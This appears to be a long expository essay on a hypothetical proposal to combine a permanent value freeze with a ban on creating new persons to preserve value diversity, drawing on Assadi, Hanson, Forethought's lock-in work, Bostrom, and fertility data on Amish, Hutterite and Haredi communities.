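# Freezing current values and forbidding new persons as a way to a stable long-run future

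## What the proposal says and why anyone would consider it

People today disagree about religion, freedom, family, the treatment of animals and what makes a life go well. Some writers on the long-run future expect most of these differences to disappear without being settled by argument. They fear that, over thousands of years, only the values of those who multiply fastest will survive.

This drastic proposal combines a value freeze, which would permanently fix the values people hold now, with a population restriction, which would forbid or cap the creation of new persons, whether by birth, by copying an existing mind or by building a new one. Both aim to preserve the present diversity of values, meaning the number of distinct value systems that survive and the share of people or resources that each commands. No known author defends the two measures together, but several have defended, analysed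 or rejected one of them, and the reasoning that connects them involves little more than school arithmetic.

### The fear of an unchosen future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls the feared outcome an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors moves the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The term is morally neutral, and such a future could turn out well. Competition can also be part of a chosen future, as when firms compete for customers under rules that a government deliberately adopted.

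Assadi's main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies supported larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the people they displaced, and he thinks most people would probably have refused the change if they had been given the choice.

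Competition could shape long-run values in two ways. It might settle into a stable state in which one set of practices stays advantageous indefinitely. It might also change what the competitors want. This second possibility makes the proposal urgent, because whoever eventually gains the power to stop the process will already hold the altered values and will choose according to them.

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent this. They are a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a technology in which defence so far outclasses attack that a community can ignore its rivals. If competition is bound to prevail where all three are missing, then

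P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who puts each factor at one half gets a minimum probability of one in eight, before any deduction for the chance that humanity dies out first. Assadi declines to defend a particular figure, but argues that a person needs quite specific and confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility. The minimum doesn't hold for anyone who thinks that people could keep control of their future without any of the three.

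In *On Evolved Values* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants, artificial as well as biological, will know plainly and abstractly that they value having more descendants. Humans now have a jumble of habits and desires that helped their ancestors reproduce, but he reasons that a simple, explicit aim guides action better across changing environments. If he is right, every other aim will survive only as a means to reproduction. This applies even to generosity. If building a useful bridge reduces the spread of whatever led someone to build it, the future will have fewer such builders.

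### Why the variety might be worth keeping

The blog post *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) reports two reasons to value diversity, both from a draft paper by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen. A society whose members care intensely about different things can pursue many goals at once, from curing cancer to helping the homeless. It also gains from people who try out unusual moral views. Most of these views will be mistaken, but later generations may recognise a few as advances, as happened with the views of the first opponents of slavery.

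*The value of moral diversity* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that about ten thousand to a million people should share power over the long-run future if the goal is to get close to the best achievable outcome. The estimate assumes that these people differ from one another as much as two randomly selected people do. In one of the models behind it, one person in 10,000 is strongly committed to the correct moral view and could do a great deal of good by acquiring distant resources that most others hardly care about. Another one in 10,000 wants those same resources for something incompatible. A group of 1,000 powerholders then has only about an 18 per cent chance of including anyone of either sort, whereas a group of 100,000 almost certainly includes both. However, larger groups are also more likely to include somebody who wants to destroy a great deal. The essay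 stresses that its totals rest on guesses, and that considerations outside the models probably favour more diversity than the range suggests.

These arguments support a value freeze less well than they might seem to. Some of the benefits come from trade, because people with different priorities can strike bargains that give each side more of what it cares about most. They could still do this with fixed values. But Forethought also counts better reflection among the benefits, since powerholders who meet equals with other views may correct their own. The early opponents of slavery mattered because other people eventually came to agree with them. A freeze would keep the dissenters but remove the chance that anyone learns from them. Only someone who thinks variety is good in itself can disregard this loss.

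### Lock-in, values and procedures

This kind of permanence is called value lock-in, and writers define it in different ways. *Value lock-in*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) similarly refers to key features of a civilisation that are almost impossible to change.

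Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman put the matter in terms of probability instead. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) they say that global value lock-in happens at a given time if two things hold:

- Before that time, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values.
- After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset of those possibilities, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside the subset.

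The lock-in is permanent if it lasts until the civilisation ends, though the three authors also call a lock-in permanent if it lasts millions of years and makes a large difference to the value of the future.

They avoid the word "impossible" because using it means having to ask who is able to make a change. Suppose that the rulers of some future state could rewrite its laws tomorrow, but that their makers designed them never to want to. Change would be possible there, but it would not happen. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls their definition the best he knows and regards such cases as central. Its authors concede a weakness: it covers both a ruler who rashly fixes his current opinions forever and a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, although it remains willing to.

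A freeze that preserved every value people now hold would still be a lock-in under this definition. Those values vary widely, but they are a small part of what people might come to value over the next million years, and the freeze would rule out the rest.

A society can fix a procedure for changing its values rather than the values themselves. For example, it could permanently require a majority of citizens to approve any change in basic law, which would leave the result open, whereas a permanent ban on slavery would freeze a particular value. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. MacAskill likewise counts values that contain a procedure for their own revision among those that might persist.

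Freezing a procedure for changing values is much easier to defend than freezing the values themselves, because it lets people correct mistakes. But if the procedure is a vote, a group that outgrows the others can decide everyone's values without breaking any rule. A strict freeze at least lets the minority keep its own values. Anyone who prefers to freeze a procedure therefore has more reason to care about who creates new voters.

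### The arithmetic of selection

Take a group that makes up 1 per cent of a population. For every member there are 99 other people, so the ratio of the group to the rest is 1 to 99. Suppose that the group grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else. The ratio then rises by about 1 per cent a year, and the group reaches half the population when the ratio reaches 1:

1.01^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.01 ≈ 460 years.

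After roughly another 460 years, everyone else makes up 1 per cent of the population. This does not depend on total population growth. The result would be the same if both groups were shrinking, so long as one shrank more slowly.

How soon a group reaches half the population depends far more on its growth advantage than on its starting size. With the same advantage, a group that starts at one in a million needs just under 1,400 years, about three times as long as one that starts at 1 per cent. If the group's numbers relative to the rest double every year, it goes from 1 per cent to half in under seven years, since seven doublings multiply its relative size by 128. From one in a million, it takes twenty years. No human community can grow that fast, although some high-fertility religious groups have outgrown their neighbours by more than one percentage point a year. A digital mind, meaning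 a mind that runs on a computer, might be able to copy itself as easily as any other program.

The weak assumption is that the advantage lasts. Over 460 years it would have to survive some sixteen generations, each of which can leave the group or have fewer children. Assadi adds that selection has also looked weak in recent centuries because technology has changed so quickly that practices useful in one period stopped being useful before they could spread everywhere. This does not reassure him about the long run, because slower change would give selection time to work.

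### Why each half fails alone

Suppose first that a society stops all births and copying, and nobody dies, but people remain free to change their minds. Conversion alone could still make a group dwindle. If 0.1 per cent of group A converts to group B each year and none return, the fraction of A that remains after t years is 0.999^t, which falls to one half after about 690 years and to one tenth after about 2,300. At a conversion rate of 1 per cent, which would still seem slow to people living through it, A halves in 69 years.

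Whether this is a loss depends on why people convert. If they hear good arguments and endorse the change, A's decline may be moral progress. In the other case, called value drift, values change without anyone choosing it and in ways that the earlier holders would not endorse. Counting people does not distinguish the two cases, so a society that wants to guarantee constant shares has to prevent both. This is why the first half of the proposal is to freeze current values.

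Now suppose the reverse, so that everyone's values are fixed, children inherit their parents' values exactly, and people may reproduce as they like. Growth rates alone then determine each group's share, which is worse for diversity than letting people change their values. Suppose A starts at 1 per cent with its growth advantage of one percentage point, but loses 0.1 per cent of its members to the rest each year. It now takes about 520 years to reach half, and it never exceeds 90 per cent, because at that level the yearly losses cancel the gains. Losses of 1 per cent a year would cancel the advantage altogether. A value freeze stops these losses, so A's share keeps rising towards 100 per cent. In open societies, defection from fast-growing groups helps keep minorities from being swamped, and a freeze without a population restriction would end that defection.

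The freeze also weakens if children do not inherit their parents' values. Older generations die and new ones with their own opinions replace them, which sociologists call cohort replacement. A freeze that binds only the living would therefore last about as long as they do. MacAskill points out that people have never been able to determine precisely what their successors will value, but that this may change once most new beings are designed.

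Freezing values and forbidding new persons would together keep the number of people in each group roughly steady, but they would not preserve everything that "diversity" covers. A group whose fixed values include thrift will save and invest more than its neighbours, so its share of resources will grow by the same compound arithmetic as before. To hold those shares constant as well, a society would have to regulate wealth.

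### How strict the restriction has to be

The argument doesn't require a total ban on new persons. If someone with the same values replaces each person who dies, every group keeps its numbers and its share, and there are still children. A ban would let those shares shift, because people who never age can still die in accidents and some ways of life are more dangerous than others. If group A loses 0.1 per cent of its members a year to accidents and group B loses half that, then under a ban the ratio of A's numbers to B's halves in about 1,400 years.

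The restriction can take several forms, which run roughly from mild to severe.

| Restriction | What it permits | Shares of each group, if values stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement quota | One new person for each death, with the same values | Constant, provided that someone fills every vacancy |
| Cap | New persons up to a ceiling | Constant only if each group has its own ceiling and fills it |
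| Temporary halt | No new persons until a set date or a later decision | Constant during the halt, apart from unequal deaths |
| Permanent ban | No new persons ever | Constant, apart from unequal deaths |

The order is rough because a cap can be generous or harsh. A cap far above the present population restricts nobody for generations, while one below it makes people wait for others to die before they may have a child. A single cap for the whole population also fails to serve the proposal's purpose, because it limits how many people there are but not whose children they are, so the faster-growing group takes a larger share of the places. Quotas allow people to be replaced but do not compel anyone to have children, so a group whose members want few children still shrinks.

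Whether the severe versions can work depends on how long people live. With ordinary lifespans, a permanent ban would end humanity and all its value systems in little more than a century, so it makes sense only for a population that does not age. A replacement quota works with ordinary lifespans, but it requires a way to ensure that newcomers share the values of the people they replace, which parents and schools have never done reliably.

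Every version short of a ban also needs an authority to grant permissions, and Hanson thinks this would let selection back in. He argues that if a democratic world government made rules about who may reproduce and how, selection would favour whoever was best at influencing that government. Under an autocrat, it would favour those who won his approval. The ban is the crudest of these rules and leaves the fewest permissions to compete for.

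### Who holds which half

Most writers on these questions describe the possibilities without recommending the proposal. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do everything a person can do at least as well and as cheaply, would make it feasible to preserve a wide variety of values for millions of years. They say much less about whether this would be desirable. They warn that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, but allow that it might be good to enshrine some basic human rights and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever being locked in. MacAskill worries about permanence more than he welcomes it, because the power to design the next generation could end moral progress if that progress depends on new people who form their views afresh.

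Open support for an immediate freeze is rare and informal. In one discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter recommends locking in values as soon as artificial superintelligence exists, then rephrases this as a prediction that a well-designed superintelligence would decide to do so itself. The proposal covers only terminal values, the things people want for their own sake, and leaves people free to revise their beliefs about how to achieve them. The same commenter suggests that, at a minimum, such a system could improve the world by present standards, prevent humans from building another superintelligence and switch itself off. That would restrict the creation of one kind of mind but not human births. Another participant doubts that anyone could cleanly separate terminal values from other values, which is a serious difficulty for a plan that freezes only terminal ones.

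The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered whether a single world authority should prevent certain kinds of mind from being created, which falls well short of a halt to all new persons. Assadi notes that indefinite life extension would let a society avoid the change in values that comes as new generations replace old ones, but he does not propose a freeze and gives two reasons for caution. The first is that people take the threat of an unchosen future seriously mainly because they doubt that decision-makers can steer history, and the same doubt should make them sceptical of any plan to steer it away from that future. The second is that the obvious way to do the steering is through a world government, which might become a global tyranny with no outside world to compare it with and no rival to bring it down.

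Hanson comes closest to stating the whole proposal. The only solution he can see is to stop evolution, or drastically slow the changes that drive selection, under a strong government that spans the entire civilisation. He rejects this option because he thinks its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. It would last only until the civilisation met expanding aliens who had made no such choice. Until then, he thinks, a society that held on to its inherited values while the universe changed around it would run a serious risk of slow decay.

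## High-fertility religious groups and the spread of values by birth

A group can spread its values by birth if it keeps growing faster than its neighbours and most of its children keep those values. A few religious communities have met both conditions for generations. The Amish and the Hutterites are Anabaptists, Christians who baptise only people old enough to choose it. Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox, Jews organise their lives around religious law and study. All three groups regard children as a blessing and put family and community ahead of many things their neighbours want. Any effect on the wider society's values is a by-product of that choice.

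### Growth in three communities

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 Amish adults and children lived in North America in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of those children join the church as young adults. Few outsiders join. The college puts the doubling time at about twenty years, although the latest annual increase, 2.5 per cent, would double the population only every 28 years if it continued. One year of estimates, pieced together from almanacs, newspaper correspondents and settlement directories, is too little to establish a slowdown. The long-term growth is clear, since there were about 5,000 Amish in 1920, according to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

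The Hutterites, who hold property in common and farm in colonies on the North American plains, once had even larger families, averaging about ten children per woman in the mid-twentieth century. Demographers still use their birth rates from that period as a benchmark for a population with almost no birth control. Hutterite families have since become much smaller, although the colonies remain close-knit. Evidently, a community can pass on its faith and way of life even as its families shrink.

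The Haredim are numerous enough to affect national politics. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (2023) counts 750,000 of them in Israel in 2009, a tenth of the population. According to Israel National News, there were about 1.45 million by 2025, or 14.3 per cent. It also reports a fertility rate of 6.5 children per woman and that 57 per cent of the community is aged 19 or under. On these figures, the ratio of Haredim to other Israelis rose by about 2.6 per cent a year. If that continued, Haredim would make up 24 per cent of Israelis in 2050 and half around 2095.

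The figure for 2050 agrees with the institute's projection, which Tercatin reported in *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*. The 2095 date is much less certain, because it assumes the growth advantage will last another seventy years. In *Demography chapter, State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025), whose projections run to the end of the 2030s, the Taub Center expects Haredi fertility to fall to 4.3 children per woman. A population roughly triples in a generation at 6.5 children per woman and roughly doubles at 4.3.

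### Leaving and joining

Birth rates alone overstate the growth of all these groups, because some children leave. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews*, about 13.3 per cent of people aged 20 to 64 had left Haredi society. Smaller shares of other groups had joined it, at 4.9 per cent of the national-religious population and 1.0 per cent of the secular population. But secular Israelis greatly outnumber Haredim, so even 1 per cent of them makes up for many of the people who leave.

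School records suggest that the losses can outweigh the gains. Weinreb and Blass (2020), of the Taub Center, found net losses from Haredi and state-religious schools and unexpected gains in secular ones. Adding these movements to official population projections considerably changed Israel's expected religious make-up. A Pew Research Center survey, described in Ynet's *Switching sides*, also found that switching had enlarged the secular group, but mainly at the expense of the moderately observant. Haredi retention remained high. The survey had only 591 respondents, too few to support strong conclusions about a minority as small as the Haredim.

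People can also leave a group without giving up its values. Fewer than one in five former Haredim call themselves completely secular, according to a study reported in The Times of Israel's *'Not an issue of faith, but rather of lifestyle'*. One of the researchers says that people often leave because they want a different way of life rather than over faith. They therefore carry some of what their parents taught them into the rest of society, where membership figures do not record it.

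### Family size and opinion in the United States

Selection can also act on a whole population, even when no group lives apart. In *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values* (2020), the economist Tom Vogl and the sociologist Jeremy Freese measured its effect on American attitudes to abortion and same-sex marriage. They analysed data on 12,017 people aged 25 or over who took part in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, between 2004 and 2018.

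Vogl and Freese's method rests on the fact that large families contribute more people to the next generation. Suppose that half of all families have one child and half have three, and that 40 per cent of the only children and 60 per cent of the others hold some opinion. Three quarters of the children come from the larger families, so 55 per cent of all children hold the opinion. If each family counted equally, the figure would be 50 per cent. Vogl and Freese call this difference of five percentage points the composition effect.

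For the real data, they weighted each respondent by one divided by the number of children in the family he or she grew up in. If s_k is the share of respondents from families with k children, and o_k is the share of those respondents who hold the opinion, then

composition effect = Σ (s_k − s*_k) × o_k, where s*_k = (s_k / k) / Σ (s_j / j).

Over the whole period, 57 per cent of respondents opposed abortion, 3.6 points more than if family size and opinion had been unrelated. Opposition to same-sex marriage was 41 per cent, 3.0 points higher than it would have been without that link. The abortion question asked whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion for any reason, so the opponents include people who would allow it in some circumstances.

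In 2018, 54.8 million American adults opposed same-sex marriage. Vogl and Freese calculate that there would have been 46.9 million without the composition effect. The difference is large in relative terms only because few opponents were left. Opposition had fallen from 58 to 25 per cent in fourteen years, a drop about ten times as large as the increase caused by a whole generation of unequal family sizes.

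Having more siblings probably does not make people conservative. When the two researchers adjusted for religiosity and education, 82 to 87 per cent of the association disappeared for abortion and 70 to 75 per cent for same-sex marriage. More religious and less educated parents have larger families, and their children tend to share their views. Selection requires only that family size and views be correlated, whatever the cause. The estimate assumes that people from large and small families would keep their present opinions if family sizes became equal, but they might not.

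Most political values showed no comparable pattern. Views on fiscal policy, immigration and gun rights had a weaker and sometimes negative association with the number of siblings, and fertility did not vary with support for the Republican Party. Unequal reproduction in the United States thus favours a cluster of beliefs about sex, marriage and the family, but has little effect on most other disagreements. The pattern may be broader in Europe. Fieder and Huber's *Demography leads to more conservative European societies* analysed two surveys with more than 187,000 participants in total and linked larger families to right-wing political attitudes as well as to conservative views on the family.

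### Why inheritance does not guarantee growth

If children of large families tend to have large families too, high-fertility groups seem bound to make the whole population grow again eventually. Collins and Page (2018) used this reasoning in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* to challenge United Nations forecasts of flat or declining populations in countries where birth rates have already fallen.

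Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, reply that the conclusion doesn't follow. Their model counts only women and divides them into a high-fertility type and a low-fertility type. Let F be the average number of daughters that a high-fertility woman has, and p the probability that a daughter stays in her mother's type. If nobody moves from the low type to the high one, the number of high-fertility women is multiplied by p × F in each generation. It shrinks whenever

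p × F < 1.

A group whose women have 1.2 daughters each, well above replacement, still declines if fewer than 83 per cent of them stay.

The Amish and the Haredim are both far above this threshold. At five children per woman, the Amish have about 2.5 daughters each, and with 85 per cent retention p × F is about 2.1. For the Haredim, 6.5 children and a loss of 13.3 per cent give about 2.8. Retention would have to fall below 40 per cent among the Amish, or 31 per cent among the Haredim, before departures alone stopped the growth. If Haredi fertility fell to 4.3, their retention threshold would rise to 47 per cent. These calculations ignore deaths in childhood and people who join from outside.

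Arenberg and colleagues are concerned with total population, whereas the argument for a freeze is about each group's share of it, which can rise even as the total falls. In one of their examples, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters and low-fertility women 0.33. A fifth of the daughters of high-fertility mothers switch type, as do a quarter of the daughters of low-fertility mothers. The population eventually shrinks by about 1.3 per cent a generation, yet the high-fertility type settles at roughly three quarters of it. Selection doesn't eliminate the low-fertility type because some daughters of high-fertility mothers keep switching to it.

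The same distinction applies to their evidence that fertility is falling. In 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, women born in the late 1980s had fewer children by age 30 than women born in the early 1950s. Fertility also fell in all sixteen subgroups of Indian women that the researchers examined. In the United States, women born in the 1970s had about 20 per cent fewer children over their lifetimes than women born in the 1940s, among both the religious and the non-religious. Such parallel declines make long-term growth less likely, but they do not reduce the relative advantage of religious families. Conversion has done more to offset that advantage, since the share of Americans who report being religious fell from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

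### Hanson's case that selection has become too weak

Hanson has recently argued in *Our Big Oops* that selection on shared norms has become too weak, whereas anyone attracted to a population restriction fears that selection will be too strong. He believes that humanity succeeded because people copied one another and groups that copied the wrong things failed. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease soon eliminated any that had adopted harmful customs. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single global elite culture. Wealth and peace keep it from failing, while activists change its norms quickly for reasons that have little to do with survival.

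Hanson calls the result cultural drift. It differs somewhat from value drift, because many people deliberately chose the changes that worry him and would defend them. He objects that these changes make a culture less able to last, with low fertility as the clearest example. He exempts technology and business practice, where people can still experiment individually and drop what fails.

Hanson expects that, if current trends continue, the world's population and economy will peak and then decline, and innovation will halt. He thinks insular, fertile groups such as the Amish and the Haredim would then dominate the world within a few centuries. He compares them to the early Christians in the Roman Empire, although Christianity grew largely by converting outsiders, which the Amish hardly do. The Amish would need just over fourteen doublings to grow from their present number to eight billion, which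 would take about 285 years at the college's doubling time and 400 at the latest annual growth rate. Hanson thinks the new majority would in time become rich and peaceful, build a monoculture of its own and begin to drift as well.

The blog post *I don't think the Amish are the future of America* replies that no group keeps its fertility high forever. Groups that remain insular stay small, and those that open up start to have fewer children. The Hutterites' smaller families are consistent with this. The Haredim fit this pattern less well, because they already make up a seventh of a developed country's population and still have more than six children per woman. Even so, size brings pressure to change. In the report that Tercatin describes, the Israel Democracy Institute warns that national output could fall by a tenth if the Haredim do not integrate further. A minority can arrange its life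 around study and family while others do much of the paid work and military service, but a majority would find this much harder.

In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a blogger who interviewed Hanson accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts that it will collapse. The prediction of collapse depends on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer new ideas, and Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson cites, says his results are not a forecast. Specialised research institutions, or machines that do the work of the missing people, could keep innovation going. This is a good objection to Hanson's prediction of centuries of decline, but it does little to weaken the claim that high-fertility groups will become a larger share of the population.

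The forum post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* questions why any of this is a problem for humanity. It argues that if the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, selection has worked as it should. The losses Hanson mentions, such as liberal values and much of what the present civilisation has made, are losses only to people who already care about those things. Hanson's answer is that lineages that adapt badly disappear, so anyone who hopes to achieve something through distant descendants must want them to survive. This gives people a reason to care about survival, but it doesn't settle how many of their values they should give up for it.

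The remedies Hanson considers include dividing the world into many small, insular societies, raising fertility, and replacing natural selection with another way of steering culture. He finds all of them difficult or costly. In an earlier essay, which the *Retrospective* summarises, he suggested founding new subcultures that would keep most modern values but adopt the insularity and large families of the groups now growing fastest. He does not recommend restricting births, which would work against this suggestion by suppressing differences in fertility, which he regards as the main selection pressure that culture still faces.

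Someone who fears selection more than drift could see the same figures as a reason to limit births, but the figures give little reason to hurry. Even if the Amish keep doubling every twenty years, there will be only about 13 million of them in a century. In that time, four or five generations of Amish children will decide whether to join the church, and their neighbours can have larger families or persuade some of the Amish to leave. There would be far less time to respond to digital minds that could copy themselves in hours.

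## Bostrom's argument about banning unwanted kinds of mind

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) is about minds that could copy themselves in hours. He asks what a society should do if the minds that copy themselves best lack most of what makes life worth living. It could ban the creation of such minds, which would be a population restriction aimed at particular kinds of person. Bostrom rejects a ban as the main strategy and would rather tax the unwanted kinds and subsidise the others. He concludes that even this milder policy needs a single authority over the whole world, and this conclusion worries critics more than any other part of his argument.

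Bostrom argues against people who trust evolution to keep producing better forms of life because it has done so until now. He thinks this record is weaker evidence than it looks, since only creatures on lucky planets are around to examine it. If life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, observers on the rest would still find a long history of progress. Even a reliable trend could end. Bostrom sees no good reason to be confident of avoiding a bad outcome, though he does not predict one.

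### Two futures with little to value

Both of his scenarios begin with uploads, which are human minds copied from brains onto computers. In the first, engineers learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules and to connect modules from different minds. Uploads rent arithmetic modules to do their accounts, language modules to put their thoughts into words, and eventually executive modules to make decisions about their personal lives. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, are less efficient, so over time they fall behind the others.

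Bostrom calls the winners mindless outsourcers. Their society might be richer and more intricate than any today, yet contain nobody who is conscious. This troubles him because nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, because he thinks it makes no basic moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

The scenario depends on whether an arithmetic module can work well without being tailored to the rest of the mind, which is still an open engineering question. If it can't, the most efficient unit may be a whole mind of roughly human size. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no compelling reason to count on it.

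In his second scenario, "all work and no fun", everyone stays conscious but spends all their time on dull, repetitive labour. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, but may not do so in an economy of copied minds.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that play would survive as a way of impressing others. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is strong enough to carry it, and much human extravagance may work in the same way. First, many such displays in nature exist to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying do not need. Second, an auditor who could inspect a mind directly might certify its qualities more easily than any display could. Third, some extravagant displays have no value in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which rival chiefs of the American Northwest destroyed their own wealth.

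Bostrom thinks people have so much freedom now because their desires have not adapted to modern conditions. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but hardly anyone wants this. Pregnancy and childhood also slow population growth. Uploads could copy themselves without these delays, and their numbers might double in days or less. Even a civilisation that expanded in every direction at the speed of light could not gain resources fast enough to match that growth, so average income would fall until most uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves.

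### Two ways to lose

Bostrom uses the term eudaemonic agents for beings that are conscious and still do some things for their own sake. Other agents could outcompete them in two senses. The eudaemonic agents might gradually lose their resources until they died out, as usually happens when one organism displaces another. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth shrank towards zero.

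He regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because the fastest-spreading agents would consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Strict property rights might protect what the eudaemonic agents already own, but would not help them much with unclaimed resources.

Bostrom's worry differs slightly from the fear of losing diversity. He wants as much of the universe as possible to contain lives worth living. If a single value system took over everything and its members flourished, neither of his two scenarios would have come true, but today's variety would have vanished. A community that keeps its members and its land while others fill the galaxy survives as a distinct value system, although its share is tiny. Someone who wants only to keep every way of life in existence could accept that result, so the case for a population restriction is stronger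 for someone who cares about each value system's share.

Bostrom rejects the view that the fitter agents deserve to win. He imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would think their victory a good thing.

### Why he rejects prevention

Bostrom sees only two ways to stop the process. A society can prevent the unwanted kinds of agent from arising, or it can change which traits help an agent multiply.

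Bostrom argues that preventing unwanted kinds of mind might require controlling how minds change as well as how they are created. Computers can check that a copied mind matches the original before anyone runs it, and error-correcting codes can make copying mistakes extremely rare. Biological parents could screen embryos or use cloning. But minds also change as they grow up, meet new ideas, acquire new abilities and exchange modules, and nobody can foresee every result. To be sure that no dangerous variant ever appeared, a society might have to ban personal experimentation, enhancement and any change in how it organises itself. Bostrom calls this a "fossilized world" and finds it undesirable in itself.

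A permanent value freeze combined with a ban on new persons would come close to that world, so this is one of the most direct objections to the proposal from a philosopher who shares its main fear. Bostrom makes the objection very briefly. He refers to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* but does not argue for his judgement, and someone frightened enough of the mindless outsourcers could reply that a static society of conscious people is better than an empty one. His practical point is harder to answer. If learning and new forms of organisation can change what people want, a society cannot freeze values without freezing much else.

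Bostrom also objects that some living people already have the unwanted preferences. They would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure to get ahead. Screening newcomers would leave these people free to multiply, and he sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical.

Bostrom's argument works well against a ban on particular kinds of mind, but less well against a ban on all new persons. If nobody may copy anyone, someone eager to copy himself remains one individual. He could still gradually hand over his mind's functions to modules, or work and save more than everyone else, so his wealth would grow. Adding a value freeze would preserve his ambitions along with everyone else's.

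Bostrom keeps a small role for prevention where it takes few resources, is ethical, and addresses a clear harm. His example is a law against building powerful artificial intelligences whose goals are hostile to human values. He also suggests "safety pacts". Before altering itself, a mind would give trusted agents, perhaps including an unaltered copy of itself, the power to reverse any change it would not have approved of beforehand. This would guard against value drift while allowing changes that people endorse. However, a voluntary pact would not restrain people who want to become outsourcers.

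### Taxing instead of banning

The simplest way to change which traits succeed is to ban outsourcing. Bostrom thinks this would be wasteful, because outsourced minds would do many jobs best. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues where it is most useful. He does not want to eliminate all non-eudaemonic agents, since many would be harmless and some would help. For example, robots without feelings might own property and still increase total wealth so much that eudaemonic agents ended up richer.

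Suppose that a country's wealth belongs half to outsourcers and half to hobbyists, Bostrom's word for minds that keep doing things themselves. The hobbyists' wealth grows by 2 per cent a year and the outsourcers' by 3 per cent. If the government does nothing, the outsourcers have about 130 times as much as the hobbyists after 500 years. Now suppose that each year it transfers 0.5 per cent of the outsourcers' wealth to the hobbyists:

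- Hobbyists: 2% + 0.5% = 2.5% a year
- Outsourcers: 3% − 0.5% = 2.5% a year

The two groups then stay equal indefinitely, and the government has not forbidden anyone to exist.

A smaller share can be protected with a lower tax. To hold the hobbyists at a fraction s of total wealth, the government must take s per cent of the outsourcers' wealth each year, and the whole economy grows at (3 − s) per cent. If the hobbyists have a tenth, the tax is 0.1 per cent and growth is 2.9 per cent. After about 410 years they own more in absolute terms than if they had been held at half of an economy that started at the same size. Bostrom says he wants to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, so in the long run he should prefer the smaller share, although someone who wants to preserve the present balance of values should not.

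Bostrom gives three reasons for a government to be involved, even though people who value this way of life can spend their own money on it. First, powerful outsourcers might rob the hobbyists, either by force or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Second, hobbyists might change their minds or have offspring with other desires, and someone would have to make up these losses. Third, the survival of flourishing minds is a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they have paid for it. A million people may all want such minds to exist in the far future, but each can see that one contribution makes almost no difference, so too few pay. The third reason is perhaps the most persuasive, because it applies even if nobody steals and nobody's values change.

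Arguably, the hobbyists would not need help. Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) sets out an argument by Paul Christiano, similar to one by Carl Shulman, that a person who cares about the distant future can first gather resources as single-mindedly as any rival, then spend them on what he values once he is safe. In the example above, patient hobbyists would postpone their hobbies and grow at 3 per cent, so no tax would be necessary.

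Tomasik thinks some altruism could plausibly survive this way, but he expects it to remain a minority value. Selfish people who hope to live for billions of years have just as much reason to be patient. The argument also fits Bostrom's second scenario better than his first, because someone can put off music and games for centuries, but a mind that has given up consciousness to stay competitive may contain nobody who wants it back.

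### Why one country cannot do it alone

A country that subsidises its hobbyists grows more slowly than it could. Imagine a rival that has no such scheme and grows at 3 per cent a year while the first country grows at 2.5 per cent. Over 500 years, the rival's size relative to the first country increases by a factor of

(1.03 / 1.025)^500 ≈ 11.

If the first country protected only a tenth of its wealth for hobbyists, the factor would be 1.6. This handicap is much smaller, but it still compounds to a factor of nearly 130 over 5,000 years.

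Selection thus returns at the level of countries. The rival may conquer its slower neighbour or leave it with a negligible part of the world. Bostrom adds that governments could foresee this and abandon their subsidies long before a rival overtook them. With uploads, the process might be very quick.

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. Because a singleton has no outside competitors, it can adopt policies that reduce growth. It would have to stop any internal group from becoming strong enough to overturn its basic laws. To do this, he suggests separate tax codes for the two kinds of agent, perhaps with a ban on creating the most dangerous ones.

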